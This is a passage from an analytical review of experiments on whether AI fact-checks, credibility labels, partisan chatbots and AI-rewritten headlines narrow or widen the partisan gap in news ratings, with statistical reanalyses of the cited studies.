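| GroundNews | A label giving its political slant, from the news-rating service GroundNews |
| Reversed GroundNews | The same kind of label with the slant reversed |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT's assessment, from "inaccurate" to "accurate" |

GroundNews labels raised accuracy ratings when a headline's slant matched the participant's politics, but were much less effective when it didn't. ChatGPT's assessments raised ratings consistently for both kinds of headline. Hoq and colleagues conclude that AI feedback "significantly moderates partisan bias".

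Consistent increases don't support the conclusion that AI assistance narrows the partisan gap, because they leave the gap as it was. At most, the result suggests that ChatGPT did not widen the gap, while the GroundNews labels may have.

Even that contrast may have little to do with people's trust in AI. GroundNews labels showed which side a headline favoured, while ChatGPT assessed whether it was accurate. An accuracy label from a human fact-checker might have worked just as evenly. To separate the effect of the source from that of the message, the researchers would have needed to present the same assessment under both names.

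Another problem is that Hoq and colleagues counted neutral headlines as moderates' own side. Moderates preferred their own side by an estimated 2.13 points. The adjustments for liberals and conservatives are −2.14 and −2.03, which leave preferences of −0.01 and 0.10 points. Liberals and conservatives both rated neutral headlines highest. The 2.13-point estimate therefore reflects moderates' taste for centrist news, and a change in it would reveal little about the gap between liberals and conservatives.

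The statistics also suggest that the key test, which examined whether political alignment mattered more in some conditions than others, left out the control group. In tests of this kind, the number of ratings equals the reported residual degrees of freedom plus the number of groups compared. A test covering all four conditions had 21,185 + 4 = 21,189 ratings, or 1,009 people rating 21 headlines each. The key test compared six groups (three conditions and two kinds of headline), so it had 15,345 + 6 = 15,351 ratings, or 731 people.

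The number of missing people, 278, matches the size of the control group that two of the researchers reported in a later paper. If they are the same people, the test compared ChatGPT's assessments with the two kinds of GroundNews label, not with unaided ratings, so it could not show whether ChatGPT narrowed the partisan gap.

Hoq and colleagues also report that the effect of ChatGPT's assessment depended on whether the headline matched the participant's politics. Ratings of matching headlines rose when ChatGPT labelled them accurate and fell sharply when it labelled them inaccurate. If people do respond more strongly to verdicts about their own side's news, favourable verdicts would widen the gap and unfavourable ones would narrow it, so the overall effect would depend on the mix of verdicts. But this analysis included only people who saw ChatGPT's assessments, so it too lacks a comparison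 with people who rated headlines unaided.

### The 2026 reanalysis

The later paper, *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026), mainly examines whether language models can stand in for human participants, but it also reports results for 278 people in a control group and 244 who saw AI credibility labels.

These are almost certainly the same people as in the earlier experiment, though Hoq and Weninger don't say so. Both papers describe Prolific participants, the same rating scale, the same four AI labels and random counts of likes and shares. The second group's size also matches. One of the earlier tests, on willingness to share, covered 487 people, exactly 244 fewer than the 731 in the three label conditions. The later paper is therefore best read as a second analysis of the same ratings rather than a replication.

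Hoq and Weninger give a clearer estimate of the partisan gap. Compared with neutral headlines, congruent headlines scored 0.701 points lower and incongruent ones 1.200 points lower, so the gap AI could remove was only 0.499 points on the 0–10 scale. But this figure covers the whole sample, and measuring how AI changes the gap requires separate figures for people with and without AI labels.

They instead report whether the labels affected liberals, moderates and conservatives differently. This difference had a partial eta squared of about 0.002, meaning that it accounted for roughly 0.2% of the variation in ratings not explained by the other factors. The AI labels' overall effect had a partial eta squared of about 0.003. Both effects were statistically significant but tiny.

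The partisan gap, meaning how much higher people rate news congruent with their politics than incongruent news, can change even when AI labels affect liberals and conservatives equally. For example, if both groups rate congruent headlines 6.0 and incongruent ones 5.0 without AI, but rate both kinds 5.8 with it, each group's average rises by 0.3 points and the gap disappears. The gap can also stay the same when the groups respond very differently, as it would if AI labels raised all of conservatives' ratings by a point and none of liberals'.

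Hoq and Weninger analysed 63 combinations of headline, political affiliation and AI label. With 21 headlines and three affiliations, this implies that each headline always had the same label. Headlines that ChatGPT labelled accurate may have been more believable to begin with, in which case comparing them with headlines it labelled inaccurate would exaggerate the labels' effect. Comparing ratings of the same headline with and without its label avoids this problem.

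Hoq and colleagues made the data from the first paper public, so other researchers could leave out moderates and compare the partisan gap in the control and ChatGPT groups. Until someone does, the experiment is weak evidence that AI narrows the gap.

### News rewritten by AI

AI can also change the news that people rate. In *Can AI Debias the News?*, Feroz and Kunst (2026) had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite ten opinion headlines and their short descriptions from MSNBC, a left-leaning broadcaster. They chose the ten that conservatives had trusted least in a pre-test of 20. Participants saw some in the original and others rewritten, and rated how trustworthy each was on a seven-point scale.

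In the first experiment, the model only replaced emotive words with milder ones, such as "attack" with "criticism". Trust among 176 conservatives rose by 0.05 points, which was not significant. A separate group of conservatives who saw both versions side by side found the milder headlines slightly less biased, so people could notice the change without trusting the headline more.

In the second experiment, the model reframed the headlines. For example, it changed the description of a Trump policy from "a license to discriminate" to "viewed as permitting discrimination". Trust rose by 0.37 points among 176 conservatives and by 0.16 among 172 liberals, so the gap between the two groups narrowed by a statistically significant 0.21 points (p = 0.009). The gap did not narrow significantly on two related questions, whether the headline told the whole story (p = 0.230) and whether people were open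 to its perspective (p = 0.054).

This is direct evidence that AI can narrow a partisan gap in ratings of news. Both sides' trust rose, so the gap didn't narrow because liberals lost confidence in their own side's news. Participants didn't know that AI had rewritten anything, so the result can't be due to people seeing AI as neutral, and a human editor might have achieved the same.

The experiment also covered only one side's news. The researchers told the model to match "a conservative communication style" and didn't test whether rewriting conservative headlines for liberals would work as well.

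Simulated participants would have made AI assistance look more effective. Feroz and Kunst had six language models answer as the participants, and all six responded to the milder wording that had no significant effect on people. In the reframing experiment, o3-mini's simulated liberals and conservatives moved 0.44 points closer together in trust, about twice as much as the real ones, though this difference was not significant. Hoq and Weninger found that the size of the partisan gap depended heavily on the model. GPT-5.2 produced a gap of 0.431 points, close to the human 0.499, but Gemma's was 0.181 and Llama's was almost zero.

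The greatest difficulty for crowd ratings is that rewriting changes the item being rated. When other conservatives compared the original and reframed versions, they said a factual claim had been added, removed or changed in 38.1% of their judgments, compared with 24.0% for the milder wording. The effect on trust remained after Feroz and Kunst adjusted for how similar in meaning people found each pair. Still, "critics view the policy as discriminatory" is a weaker claim than "the policy is discriminatory", and people on both sides may reasonably trust it more. If a platform showed raters the new version, it would learn how credible that version was, while its users went on sharing the original.

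## The case that AI assistance moves both sides alike and leaves the gap

AI assistance could make liberals and conservatives better at rating news without narrowing the gap between their ratings. Research on human fact-checkers supports this possibility if AI verdicts work like other corrections. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) reports that most studies find a person's politics makes little or no difference to how well corrections work, and that fact-checks influence even people who distrust fact-checkers.

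The gap can change even when both sides respond to an AI verdict in the same way. Suppose a conservative thinks a story is 50% likely to be true, a liberal thinks it is 20% likely, and the verdict quadruples the odds for both. They end up at 80% and 50%, still 30 points apart. If they had started at 80% and 50%, the same verdict would have taken them to 94% and 80%, shrinking the gap to 14 points. Evidence that both sides respond to AI therefore doesn't show that the gap stays the same, and researchers need to compare the ratings themselves.

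### An early test with full articles

In *Rating Reliability and Bias in News Articles*, Horne, Nevo and colleagues (2019) ran an early direct test with 654 Mechanical Turk workers. The researchers drew articles at random from mainstream, unreliable and hyperpartisan sources. Four of them and an outside communications expert then checked each article for faults such as a misleading headline, missing evidence or one-sided reporting. They used only the articles on which all five agreed: 11 reliable, 13 unreliable, 16 biased and 9 unbiased.

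Workers read the headline and full text but didn't see the publisher or the journalist's name. They rated reliability and bias on scales from 1 to 10. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three conditions:

- The text group saw only the article.
- The score group also saw a line in bold red giving the AI's estimate of the chance that the article was reliable or biased.
- The explanation group saw the score and the four features of the writing that mattered most to it, with examples highlighted in the article.

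The AI was a pair of random forests, not a chatbot. Random forests are statistical models that combine many decision trees, and these judged articles by features such as word choice, emotional tone and sentence complexity. They classified every article in the study correctly, so the experiment tested only how people respond to correct advice.

| Type of article and what workers rated | Text only | AI score | AI score with explanation |
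|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable articles, for reliability | 6.64 | 7.34 | 7.10 |
| Unreliable articles, for reliability | 5.01 | 4.79 | 3.84 |
| Unbiased articles, for bias | 4.37 | 4.42 | 3.89 |
| Biased articles, for bias | 6.58 | 6.97 | 7.15 |

The score alone significantly raised ratings of reliable articles but had no significant effect on ratings of unreliable ones. With an explanation, the average rating of unreliable articles fell by more than a point. Discernment, the difference between the first two rows, doubled from 1.63 points to 3.26.

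The researchers then tested whether the AI's effect depended on a worker's political leaning and found no significant interaction for any of the four types of article. Leaning on its own was related to ratings only for reliable articles, which very liberal workers rated as more reliable than other workers did. He et al. cite the experiment as evidence that politics has little influence on how well corrections work.

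The AI's effect did depend on whether workers trusted the mainstream media, both for reliable articles (F = 4.68) and for unreliable ones (F = 4.16). Republicans trust mainstream outlets less than Democrats do, so there may be a political difference that the test of political leaning didn't detect. But these two results came from a set of 24 tests, and about one in 20 such tests will be significant by chance.

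The test of political leaning also has the same basic limitation as Hoq and Weninger's reanalysis. Because it pooled left-leaning and right-leaning articles, it could detect whether the AI moved liberals and conservatives by different amounts overall, but not whether it changed how much each group favoured its own side.

### The gap in ratings of biased articles

Horne and colleagues published enough detail about the biased articles for a rough estimate of the missing quantity. A high rating here means that a worker found the article more biased. If people favour their own side, conservatives should give left-leaning articles higher bias ratings than liberals do, and liberals should give right-leaning articles higher ratings than conservatives do. Averaging the two differences gives the partisan gap:

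Gap = [(conservatives − liberals, on left-leaning articles) + (liberals − conservatives, on right-leaning articles)] ÷ 2

| Average bias rating | Text only | AI score | AI score with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning articles: liberals | 6.82 | 6.90 | 7.39 |
| Left-leaning articles: conservatives | 6.84 | 7.95 | 6.91 |
| Right-leaning articles: liberals | 6.49 | 6.97 | 6.72 |
| Right-leaning articles: conservatives | 6.30 | 7.37 | 6.54 |
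| Gap, calculated from the published means | 0.11 | 0.33 | −0.15 |

The last row is calculated from the published means, and Horne and colleagues do not report it. Averaging the two differences cancels any tendency of one side to rate all articles more harshly. In the score group, for example, conservatives rated both kinds of article as more biased than liberals did, and only part of that difference counts towards the gap. The gap in the explanation group is negative because liberals rated left-leaning articles as more biased than conservatives did.

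The measured gap was 0.22 points wider with the score and about a quarter of a point narrower with the explanation. Neither change is strong evidence, because the study had so few conservatives: 46 in the text group, 39 in the score group and 45 in the explanation group. The researchers kept only one rating of a biased article from each worker, so if half of those articles leaned left and half right, each conservative average comes from only about 20 people.

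The published standard deviations, which measure how widely individual ratings vary, make it possible to estimate the uncertainty. The text group had 94 liberals and 46 conservatives, or about 47 and 23 for each slant, and a standard deviation of 2.28:

Standard error of the gap = ½ × 2.28 × √(1/47 + 1/47 + 1/23 + 1/23) ≈ 0.41

The same calculation gives about 0.45 for the score group. The standard error of the change between the two groups is √(0.41² + 0.45²) ≈ 0.61, and the 95% interval extends 1.96 × 0.61 ≈ 1.2 points either side of the estimate. The score might therefore have narrowed the gap by as much as 1.0 point or widened it by as much as 1.4. For the explanation, the interval extends about 1.0 point either side, from a narrowing of 1.3 to a widening of 0.8.

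These ranges are very wide for an experiment in which the AI's average effects were mostly smaller than a point. The same data give much more precise estimates of the average effects. For example, the explanation raised bias ratings of biased articles by 0.57 points, with an interval of about 0.4 points on either side.

The gap was also close to zero without AI assistance, so there was almost nothing to narrow. Horne and colleagues note that they didn't choose articles for their ideological content, and that a gap might have appeared if left-leaning and right-leaning articles had covered the same topics. Hiding the publisher removed another common source of disagreement. One worker said they relied on the AI because they knew nothing about the subject, and someone in that position has little partisan opinion to overcome. We can't tell from this result how AI assistance would affect ratings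 of stories that already divide the two sides. A rating of bias also isn't quite the same as a rating of credibility, and the researchers didn't publish the same breakdown for reliability.

### Why interactions need much larger samples

This imprecision would have been hard to avoid, because an interaction takes far more data to measure than an average effect. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2023), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, explains why. Suppose half of N people get AI assistance, the sample contains equal numbers of liberals and conservatives, and ratings have a standard deviation of σ. Then:

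Standard error of the average effect = 2σ ÷ √N

Standard error of the interaction = 4σ ÷ √N

The AI's average effect is the difference between two averages, each from half the sample. The interaction is the AI's effect on liberals minus its effect on conservatives, so it involves four averages, each from a quarter of the sample. Its standard error is twice as large because it combines twice as many averages, and each is noisier because it comes from a smaller group.

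Interactions also tend to be smaller than average effects. If AI lowers trust in a false story by 25 points among liberals and 15 among conservatives, the average effect is 20 and the interaction is 10. The interaction is half as large as the average effect and has twice the standard error, so its ratio to its standard error is a quarter as large. Because the standard error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, a study needs 16 times as many people to detect the interaction as reliably as the average effect. That multiple falls to four if the interaction is as large as the average effect, and to one if it is twice as large.

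A study's power is its chance of finding a significant effect when a real one of a given size exists. Gelman calculates that a study with 80% power for the average effect has only 10% power for an interaction half as large. When such a study does find a significant interaction, its estimate will on average be more than three times the true size. So a significant change in the partisan gap is also suspect if it comes from a small study.

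Data Colada, a blog about research methods, gives a similar example. Suppose 100 people are enough to detect a treatment's effect, and another condition reduces that effect by 70%. Showing that the reduction is real would take 800 people. The blog also warns against inferring an interaction because one effect is significant and another isn't. An AI label might have almost the same effect on Republicans and Democrats, yet the effect could be statistically significant for only one party.

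Underpowered tests of interactions are common. In *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?*, Sommet and colleagues (2023) examined 159 studies from influential psychology journals and found that the studies' median power to detect an interaction of typical size was 18%.

The experiment on full articles was also too small to reliably detect a half-point difference in the partisan gap between the text and explanation groups. Given the standard errors above, it had about a 16% chance of doing so. For an 80% chance, those two groups would have needed about 3,900 people instead of 443, assuming the same political mix and one rating per person.

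Instead of recruiting that many people, researchers can collect more ratings from each person or use a mixed design, in which each participant experiences some of the conditions being compared. In simulations by Sommet and colleagues, mixed designs raised power by 75% without adding participants. For example, a study of the partisan gap could have everyone rate both congruent and incongruent news, so that a person's general harshness would cancel out.

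### Larger tests of labels and verdicts

Horne (2024) returned to the question in *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* with a sample three times as large. The 2,049 participants, all Facebook and Twitter users, each saw eight posts, half of them false. In four of the five groups, the false posts had warnings attributed to the platform, other users, fact-checkers or AI. Every kind of warning lowered trust in false posts, and the AI warnings were the most effective, by a modest margin.

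None of the interactions between political leaning and the warnings was significant. But only 418 participants were conservative, or about 84 in each group, so the test could have missed a moderate difference. The effect sizes weakly suggested that AI warnings influenced conservatives more. Trust in the media mattered again. AI warnings worked better than all the others among people with low trust in news organisations, but had no advantage among people with high trust.

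The posts could be about any subject, so this test also measured how far each side moved overall, not the partisan gap.

In *Althea*, Churina, Jaidka and colleagues (2026) tested newer forms of assistance by randomly assigning 640 Americans to read unrelated news, see an AI verdict with a summary of the evidence, or explore the evidence with an AI guide. Both kinds of AI assistance raised accuracy to about 84%, compared with 59% in the unrelated-news group.

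The verdict helped people improve on about 1.4 more claims out of five, and this benefit did not depend significantly on party. For each step towards the Republican end of a seven-point party scale, the benefit changed by −0.035 claims (standard error 0.055, p = 0.527). That estimate is small but imprecise. Over the six steps from one end of the scale to the other, the 95% interval runs from about 0.9 fewer claims for the strongest Republicans to 0.4 more. A difference of 0.9 claims would be large relative to a benefit of 1.4.

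The AI guide's benefit was less even, falling by 0.123 claims for each step towards the Republican end of the scale (p = 0.026). After correction for testing two interactions, the p-value was 0.052, and Churina and colleagues don't treat the pattern as confirmed. The intervals for the two kinds of assistance overlap widely, so the experiment doesn't show that a verdict helps the parties more evenly than a guide does. Both results measure accuracy, not the partisan gap.

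In the experiment with ChatGPT's credibility labels, Hoq and colleagues found that people who saw the labels gave fairly uniform accuracy ratings across the political spectrum. But liberals reacted most strongly to negative labels, while conservatives' ratings shifted more moderately. A platform that used AI mainly to flag false stories might therefore see a partisan difference that does not appear in the average over all labels.

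### Chatbots that lean left or right

If both sides respond alike because they see AI as neutral, a chatbot with obvious political leanings should divide them. He and colleagues tested this with 705 Americans in two studies. They built two versions of a chatbot on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, instructed one to reflect left-leaning principles and the other right-leaning ones, and limited each mostly to news sources from its own side. Participants weren't told the bots had political leanings, but they saw examples of each bot's sources, such as MSNBC and *Mother Jones* for the left-leaning bot and Fox News and Breitbart for the right-leaning one. Coloured badges in the replies marked each source as left or right.

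Each participant first rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale. The headlines were balanced between true and false and between those favourable to Democrats and to Republicans, according to a separate group of 356 people. Participants then asked a bot about each headline, with as many follow-up questions as they liked, and rated it again. In the first study, everyone used one bot for four headlines and the other for the rest. In the second, participants chose one bot for all eight.

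| Average change in trust after a correct verdict | First study (412 people, both bots) | Second study (293 people, chosen bot) |
|---|---|---|
| True headlines | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| False headlines | −0.78 | −0.85 |

These are large changes on a five-point scale, and the bot's perceived politics made little difference to most of them. Its politics had no detectable effect on how far trust in false headlines fell. But in the first study only, trust in true headlines that favoured the other side rose less when participants saw the bot as politically distant from themselves than when they saw it as more moderate.

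The researchers measured a participant's distance from the bot and from the headline on seven-point scales. Their estimates for true headlines in the first study imply:

Change in trust for each extra point of distance from the bot = 0.099 − 0.051 × distance from the headline

For a headline four points from the participant's own politics, each extra point of political distance between the participant and the bot reduces the rise in trust by about 0.1, so a bot four points away would raise trust by about 0.4 less than one that matched the participant exactly. That is sizeable compared with the average rise of 0.93, although a straight-line estimate may exaggerate it. In direct comparisons between groups, distant bots raised trust significantly less than bots at a middle distance, but not significantly less than close ones.

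This exception matters for the partisan gap because people tend to trust true news too little when it favours the other side. A bot that raises this trust less leaves more of the gap. The second study found no such pattern, perhaps because most people avoided the opposing bot. About 89% of liberals chose the left-leaning bot and 64% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one.

Some of the best evidence that AI leaves the gap alone comes from comparing liberals' and conservatives' trust before and after they talked with the bots. Beforehand, conservatives trusted fact-checked true headlines less than liberals did. The researchers measured the difference with Cliff's delta, which is the chance that a randomly chosen liberal rating is higher than a randomly chosen conservative one, minus the chance that it is lower. After the bots gave correct verdicts, trust rose on both sides and the difference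 barely changed, going from 0.15 to 0.16 in the first study and from 0.28 to 0.23 in the second.

The results for true headlines from Reuters and the Associated Press are harder to interpret. In the second study, the two sides' trust didn't differ significantly beforehand, but conservatives' trust was significantly lower afterwards (a delta of 0.17). The gap could have widened when people chose their own bots. But that inference could also be the mistake Data Colada describes, since a difference can become significant without growing by a significant amount.

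The second study also reports a result about false headlines inconsistently. The coefficient for political distance from the headline is 0.157, and a positive value means that trust fell less for headlines from the other side than for those that favoured the participant's own side, which would tend to narrow the gap. But He and colleagues describe a smaller fall for headlines that favoured the participant's own side, which would tend to widen it. Until they resolve the discrepancy, the result can't support either conclusion.

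The design leaves two further doubts. First, everyone rated the headlines without a bot and then with one, and no group rated them twice without a bot, so some of the change may have come from taking a second look. Second, the two bots mostly agreed with each other. Both had to cite fact-checkers such as Snopes where possible, and both usually gave the correct verdict. The study shows that people accept mostly sound verdicts from a bot that cites the other side's media, but they might be less accepting if the verdicts themselves favoured the other side.

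People may also react more strongly when told that an AI is biased. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports that ChatGPT was less persuasive when participants had been led to see it as biased against their party. The effect was somewhat larger among Democrats, but the difference between the parties wasn't significant (p = 0.40). Even without such a message, though, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against them, so AI could have less influence on Republicans even if perceived bias puts off both parties equally.

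### AI summaries of evidence for crowd workers

A platform could have AI summarise the evidence for its raters without giving any verdicts. In *Efficiency and Effectiveness of LLM-Based Summarization of Evidence in Crowdsourced Fact-Checking*, Roitero, Wright and colleagues (2025) tested this with 200 American workers on Prolific. The workers judged 120 statements that PolitiFact had already rated, using its six-level scale from "pants on fire" to "true". Half could open full web pages as evidence, and the other half could open summaries of those pages by Meta's language model Llama 3.

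The summaries saved time without a detectable loss of quality. Individual workers matched PolitiFact's exact rating 31% of the time with or without summaries, and those with summaries agreed with one another significantly more. Workers with summaries could also make about 15% more judgments in the same time. (The paper's conclusion says "nearly double", but the timings it reports support the lower figure.)

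The experiment did not measure the partisan gap. Roitero and colleagues recorded workers' party and ideology and found no significant relationship between workers' demographics and their accuracy. But they did not report whether Democrats and Republicans rated the same statements differently, or whether summaries changed that difference. The greater agreement among workers could equally mean that the parties moved closer together or that people within each party gave less erratic answers.

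The experiment also had no group that rated without evidence, so it compares AI summaries with web pages, not with unaided rating. That comparison is still useful because Resnick and colleagues found that links chosen by other people reduced partisan disagreement. However, their raters saw links that were popular with liberals, moderates and conservatives. In the test of summaries, about 85% of workers in each group opened just one item per statement, usually the first. If workers read only one summary, the choice of which page to summarize could affect the partisan gap as much as the summary's wording.

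The data are public, so other researchers could compare the parties' ratings, but they would have few ratings to work with. Five workers judged each statement in each group, and the summary group contained only about 31 Republicans. An analysis could detect a large change in the partisan gap, but probably not a modest one.

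## The case that AI assistance helps one side more and can widen the gap

AI assistance could widen the partisan gap if liberals and conservatives use it differently. One side may accept AI verdicts more readily, or the two sides may turn to different chatbots. A chatbot may also answer the same question differently depending on who asks. Some evidence supports each possibility, but most of it concerns trust in AI or the content of AI answers. Only one small experiment found a wider gap in people's judgments of news.

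### Stronger effects on progressives

Guohou Shan, Jason Thatcher and Sunil Wattal compared AI and human fact-checks in two online experiments with 370 social media users in the United States and the United Kingdom. Their paper is due to appear in *MIS Quarterly*, and CU Boulder's *AI fact‑checking works, but mostly for progressives* describes the experiments. Participants saw realistic posts about climate change, vaccines, immigration and taxes, some false and some accurate. The researchers varied whether an AI, a human or nobody had checked a post, and whether its source had a high or low reputation. Participants then rated how believable the post was and said whether they would discuss or share it.

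In one set of experiments, AI fact-checks reduced belief in false posts more than human fact-checks did, but mainly among progressives. Conservatives responded about equally to both and relied more on the source's reputation. Shan's 2024 doctoral dissertation, *Online Misinformation and Fact-Checking*, describes what appear to be the same experiments and adds that AI's advantage among progressives was greater when the person posting had a high reputation.

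CU Boulder reports the direction of these effects but not their size, and the sample was small for this kind of comparison. If each participant rated one post, about 247 of the 370 would have seen a fact-check. By Gelman's formula, the difference between progressives and conservatives in AI's advantage would then have a standard error of 4σ ÷ √247, or about 0.25 standard deviations. The difference would have to be at least about 0.7 standard deviations, which is large, for the experiments to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Participants probably rated more than one post, which would make the estimate more precise.

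A stronger effect on progressives also doesn't have to widen the partisan gap. Suppose an AI fact-check lowers progressives' belief in every false post by one point and has no effect on conservatives:

| False post | Progressives' belief without AI | Progressives' belief with AI | Conservatives' belief, with or without AI | Change in the difference between the sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suits conservatives | 3 | 2 | 5 | From 2 to 3 |
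| Suits progressives | 5 | 4 | 3 | From 2 to 1 |

The two sides move apart on posts that suit conservatives and closer together on posts that suit progressives. Averaged over both posts, the gap between congruent and incongruent ratings stays at two points. In this example, AI would widen the gap overall only if most of the false posts it corrected suited conservatives. That could happen on X, where Republicans' posts receive about 70% of the Community Notes rated helpful.

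The result can be consistent with Chung, Moon and Jones-Jang (2023), who found that partisanship affected the credibility of corrections less when the source was AI than when it was human experts. They compared corrections that suited participants' politics with corrections that didn't, whereas Shan and his co-authors compared progressives with conservatives. Partisanship could affect both groups' judgments less when the source is AI, even if progressives give AI more weight than conservatives do.

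The result from Shan and his co-authors is harder to reconcile with Hegemann's finding that AI labels worked slightly better than fact-checkers' labels among Republicans. The dates may explain the difference. Shan and his co-authors used news from 2020 and 2022, when few people had used a chatbot, and Hegemann ran her experiment in 2025. Thatcher suggests that conservatives trust humans because humans are familiar and predictable, and conservatives may since have become familiar with AI too. His explanation also has to account for the many Republicans who think human fact-checkers are biased.

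### Judging news with an AI probability

In *Artificial Intelligence, Misinformation, and Ideological Bias*, Manghi reports a laboratory experiment at Luiss, a university in Rome. The 76 participants each judged 30 short news items true or false, ten in each of three phases. In the first phase, people wrote all the items. In the second, ChatGPT wrote the false ones, but participants didn't know this. In the third, ChatGPT again wrote the false items, and participants saw an AI's estimate of the probability that each item was true.

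Participants also gave their views on foreign policy, immigration, the economy and LGBT rights. Manghi converted each view to a scale from −1 (most progressive) to +1 (most conservative), and gave each item a direction of −1 or +1 according to which position it would support if true. Then:

Congruence = participant's position × item's direction

Congruence bias = congruence for false items, and −congruence for true items

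The congruence-bias index is positive when a person's politics pull them towards the wrong answer, either because a false item suits their views or because a true one doesn't.

| | Phase 1: human-written news | Phase 2: false news written by AI | Phase 3: AI probability shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 81.8% | 83.8% | 80.4% |
| True items rejected, as a share of all answers | 9.7% | 8.3% | 12.3% |
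| Rise in errors per point of congruence bias | 6.3 percentage points | 1.3 points | 15.2 points |

Average accuracy did not change significantly between phases, but people's politics predicted their errors much more strongly in the third phase than in the first. The increase was 8.9 percentage points (p = 0.022, 95% interval 1.6 to 16.6).

That figure implies a partisan gap. An error means calling a false item true or a true item false. For both kinds of item, the estimates imply that one point of congruence makes a "true" answer more likely by the amount in the last row. Someone halfway to either political extreme has a congruence of +0.5 with items from their own side and −0.5 with items from the other, a difference of one point. They would call congruent items true about 6 percentage points more often than comparable incongruent ones in the first phase, and about 15 points more often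 in the third.

Cheering is an unlikely explanation, because participants earned €5 for each correct answer on three randomly chosen items, one from each phase.

Nobody judged the third-phase items without the AI's estimate, which weakens the evidence. Everyone also went through the phases in the same order, so tiredness or practice could have contributed to the change. Manghi adjusts for an item's position within its phase, but this can't remove an effect that builds up across phases.

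The mix of news topics also changed between phases. LGBT rights accounted for 18% of the items participants saw in the first phase, 7% in the second and 36% in the third. Manghi's adjustment for topic allows for some topics being harder than others, but not for politics affecting judgments more on some topics than on others. Participants' own views varied most on LGBT rights.

In the second phase, the influence of participants' politics fell by 5.0 points, even though the task had not changed and they had no AI assistance. The drop was not statistically significant, but it shows roughly how much the result can move without AI assistance, which makes the later rise of 8.9 points less impressive.

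The small number of news items may be a bigger problem than the small number of participants. Each of the 76 participants made ten judgments per phase, which partly makes up for the small sample. But each phase drew on a pool of just 16 items, and Manghi's statistics allow for chance differences between participants but not between items. The p-value is therefore better evidence that the pattern would hold for other students judging the same items than that it would hold for other news.

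Participants also may not have paid much attention to the AI. They saw a number without any reasons, and didn't know that it came from Grok, the chatbot built into X, or how accurate Grok was. When the AI was ten percentage points more confident in the correct answer, errors fell by only 1.0 point (p = 0.719).

Participants made more errors when the AI was unsure, meaning it gave a probability between 35% and 65%. The difference was 26.4 points, or 15.8 (p = 0.099) after Manghi adjusted for item characteristics. But the items the AI was unsure about may also have been the hardest. The increase in errors was no larger when people's politics favoured the wrong answer.

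If people mostly ignored the AI's estimates, the estimates themselves are unlikely to have widened the gap. Manghi suggests that the AI's presence may have made participants more suspicious in general, and that they applied this suspicion mainly to news they disliked. Participants rejected more true items in the third phase than in the second, which fits this explanation, though the increase narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055). Researchers could test the explanation by showing everyone the same items and randomly choosing who sees the AI's estimates.

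Manghi's more cautious conclusion, that AI verification doesn't automatically correct ideological errors, has better support than the claim that it makes them worse. This conclusion may apply mainly to AI scores shown without an explanation, because in the earlier experiment with full articles, people's ratings of unreliable articles fell significantly only when the AI explained its score.

### Distrust of the chatbot and its sources

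People may also resist an AI because someone has told them it favours the other party. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* tested such warnings on 2,144 Americans. Each had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. The researchers told ChatGPT to persuade them of the view most economists hold, without making anything up.

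Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the other party. Others read the same warning with details of that party's links to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and saw a photograph of him with one of the party's politicians. The details were true whichever party was named, since Altman had given money to Joe Biden's campaign and to Donald Trump's inaugural fund.

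| Message before the conversation | Average fall in agreement with the misconception (0–4 scale) | Loss of persuasive effect (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | – |
| Training data favours the other party | 0.93 | 23% (9–35%) |
| The same, with details about Altman | 0.86 | 28% (16–40%) |

A fourth group read only that AI can be biased, with no mention of a party, and this warning made no significant difference. The stronger partisan warning also cut the share of people who completely abandoned their misconception from 34.4% to 22.1%. People who read it wrote more and argued more with ChatGPT, which suggests that they were defending their views rather than losing interest.

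The warnings' effects on Republicans and Democrats didn't differ significantly, so they wouldn't favour either side if both heard them equally often. Outside an experiment, one side might hear them more often. Trump has repeatedly called AI "woke" and issued an executive order against "woke AI" in the federal government. If such messages reached only Republicans and worked as well as the stronger warning, a conversation would move Republicans by about 0.34 points less on the five-step scale. However, Democrats have their own reasons to distrust AI, and some left-wing organisers have urged people to stop using ChatGPT.

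The experiment measured beliefs about economics, so it doesn't show that warnings widen the gap in news ratings. ChatGPT also kept about 72% of its persuasive effect after the stronger warning.

Zhu and colleagues found that correcting fake news that suits someone's politics works better when the AI cites a source from that person's own side. An AI that relied mainly on outlets Democrats trust might therefore do more to correct Democrats' belief in false pro-Democratic stories than Republicans' belief in false pro-Republican ones. Favouritism would then fall more among Democrats than among Republicans.

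The left- and right-leaning chatbots that He and colleagues built both cited fact-checking sites. The researchers suggest that conservatives' distrust of these sites may partly explain why conservatives still trusted true headlines less than liberals did.

### Different chatbots for each party

Users of X can ask an AI to check a post by mentioning its account in a reply. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) analysed 1,671,841 English-language requests of this kind from February to September 2025. People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republican than Democratic, while the opposite was true of those who asked Perplexity, a rival chatbot. Both chatbots were available on X, so the mix of people on the site can't explain both patterns.

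Requests to Grok are an imperfect measure of whose help people want, because some users mention the chatbot to mock whoever wrote the post. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, examined 47,899 requests from early 2026 and classified 24.4% as rhetorical or as containing no question.

Using different chatbots would matter most if the chatbots gave different verdicts. To check Grok's answers, Wack and Warren had one of Perplexity's models judge a sample of the same posts. When the Perplexity model could reach a conclusion, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of Grok's "false" ones. If that model behaves like Perplexity's account on X, a Republican who asked Grok and a Democrat who asked Perplexity would get the same answer about four times in five.

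The remaining disagreements would widen the partisan gap only if each chatbot tended to favour its users' side, which the comparison did not test. Grok's users also do not seem to have got especially poor advice. Wack and Warren cite a later version of the study of requests on X, in which Grok-3 agreed with a professional fact-checker on 57.9% of ratings and the fact-checkers agreed with one another on 59.3%.

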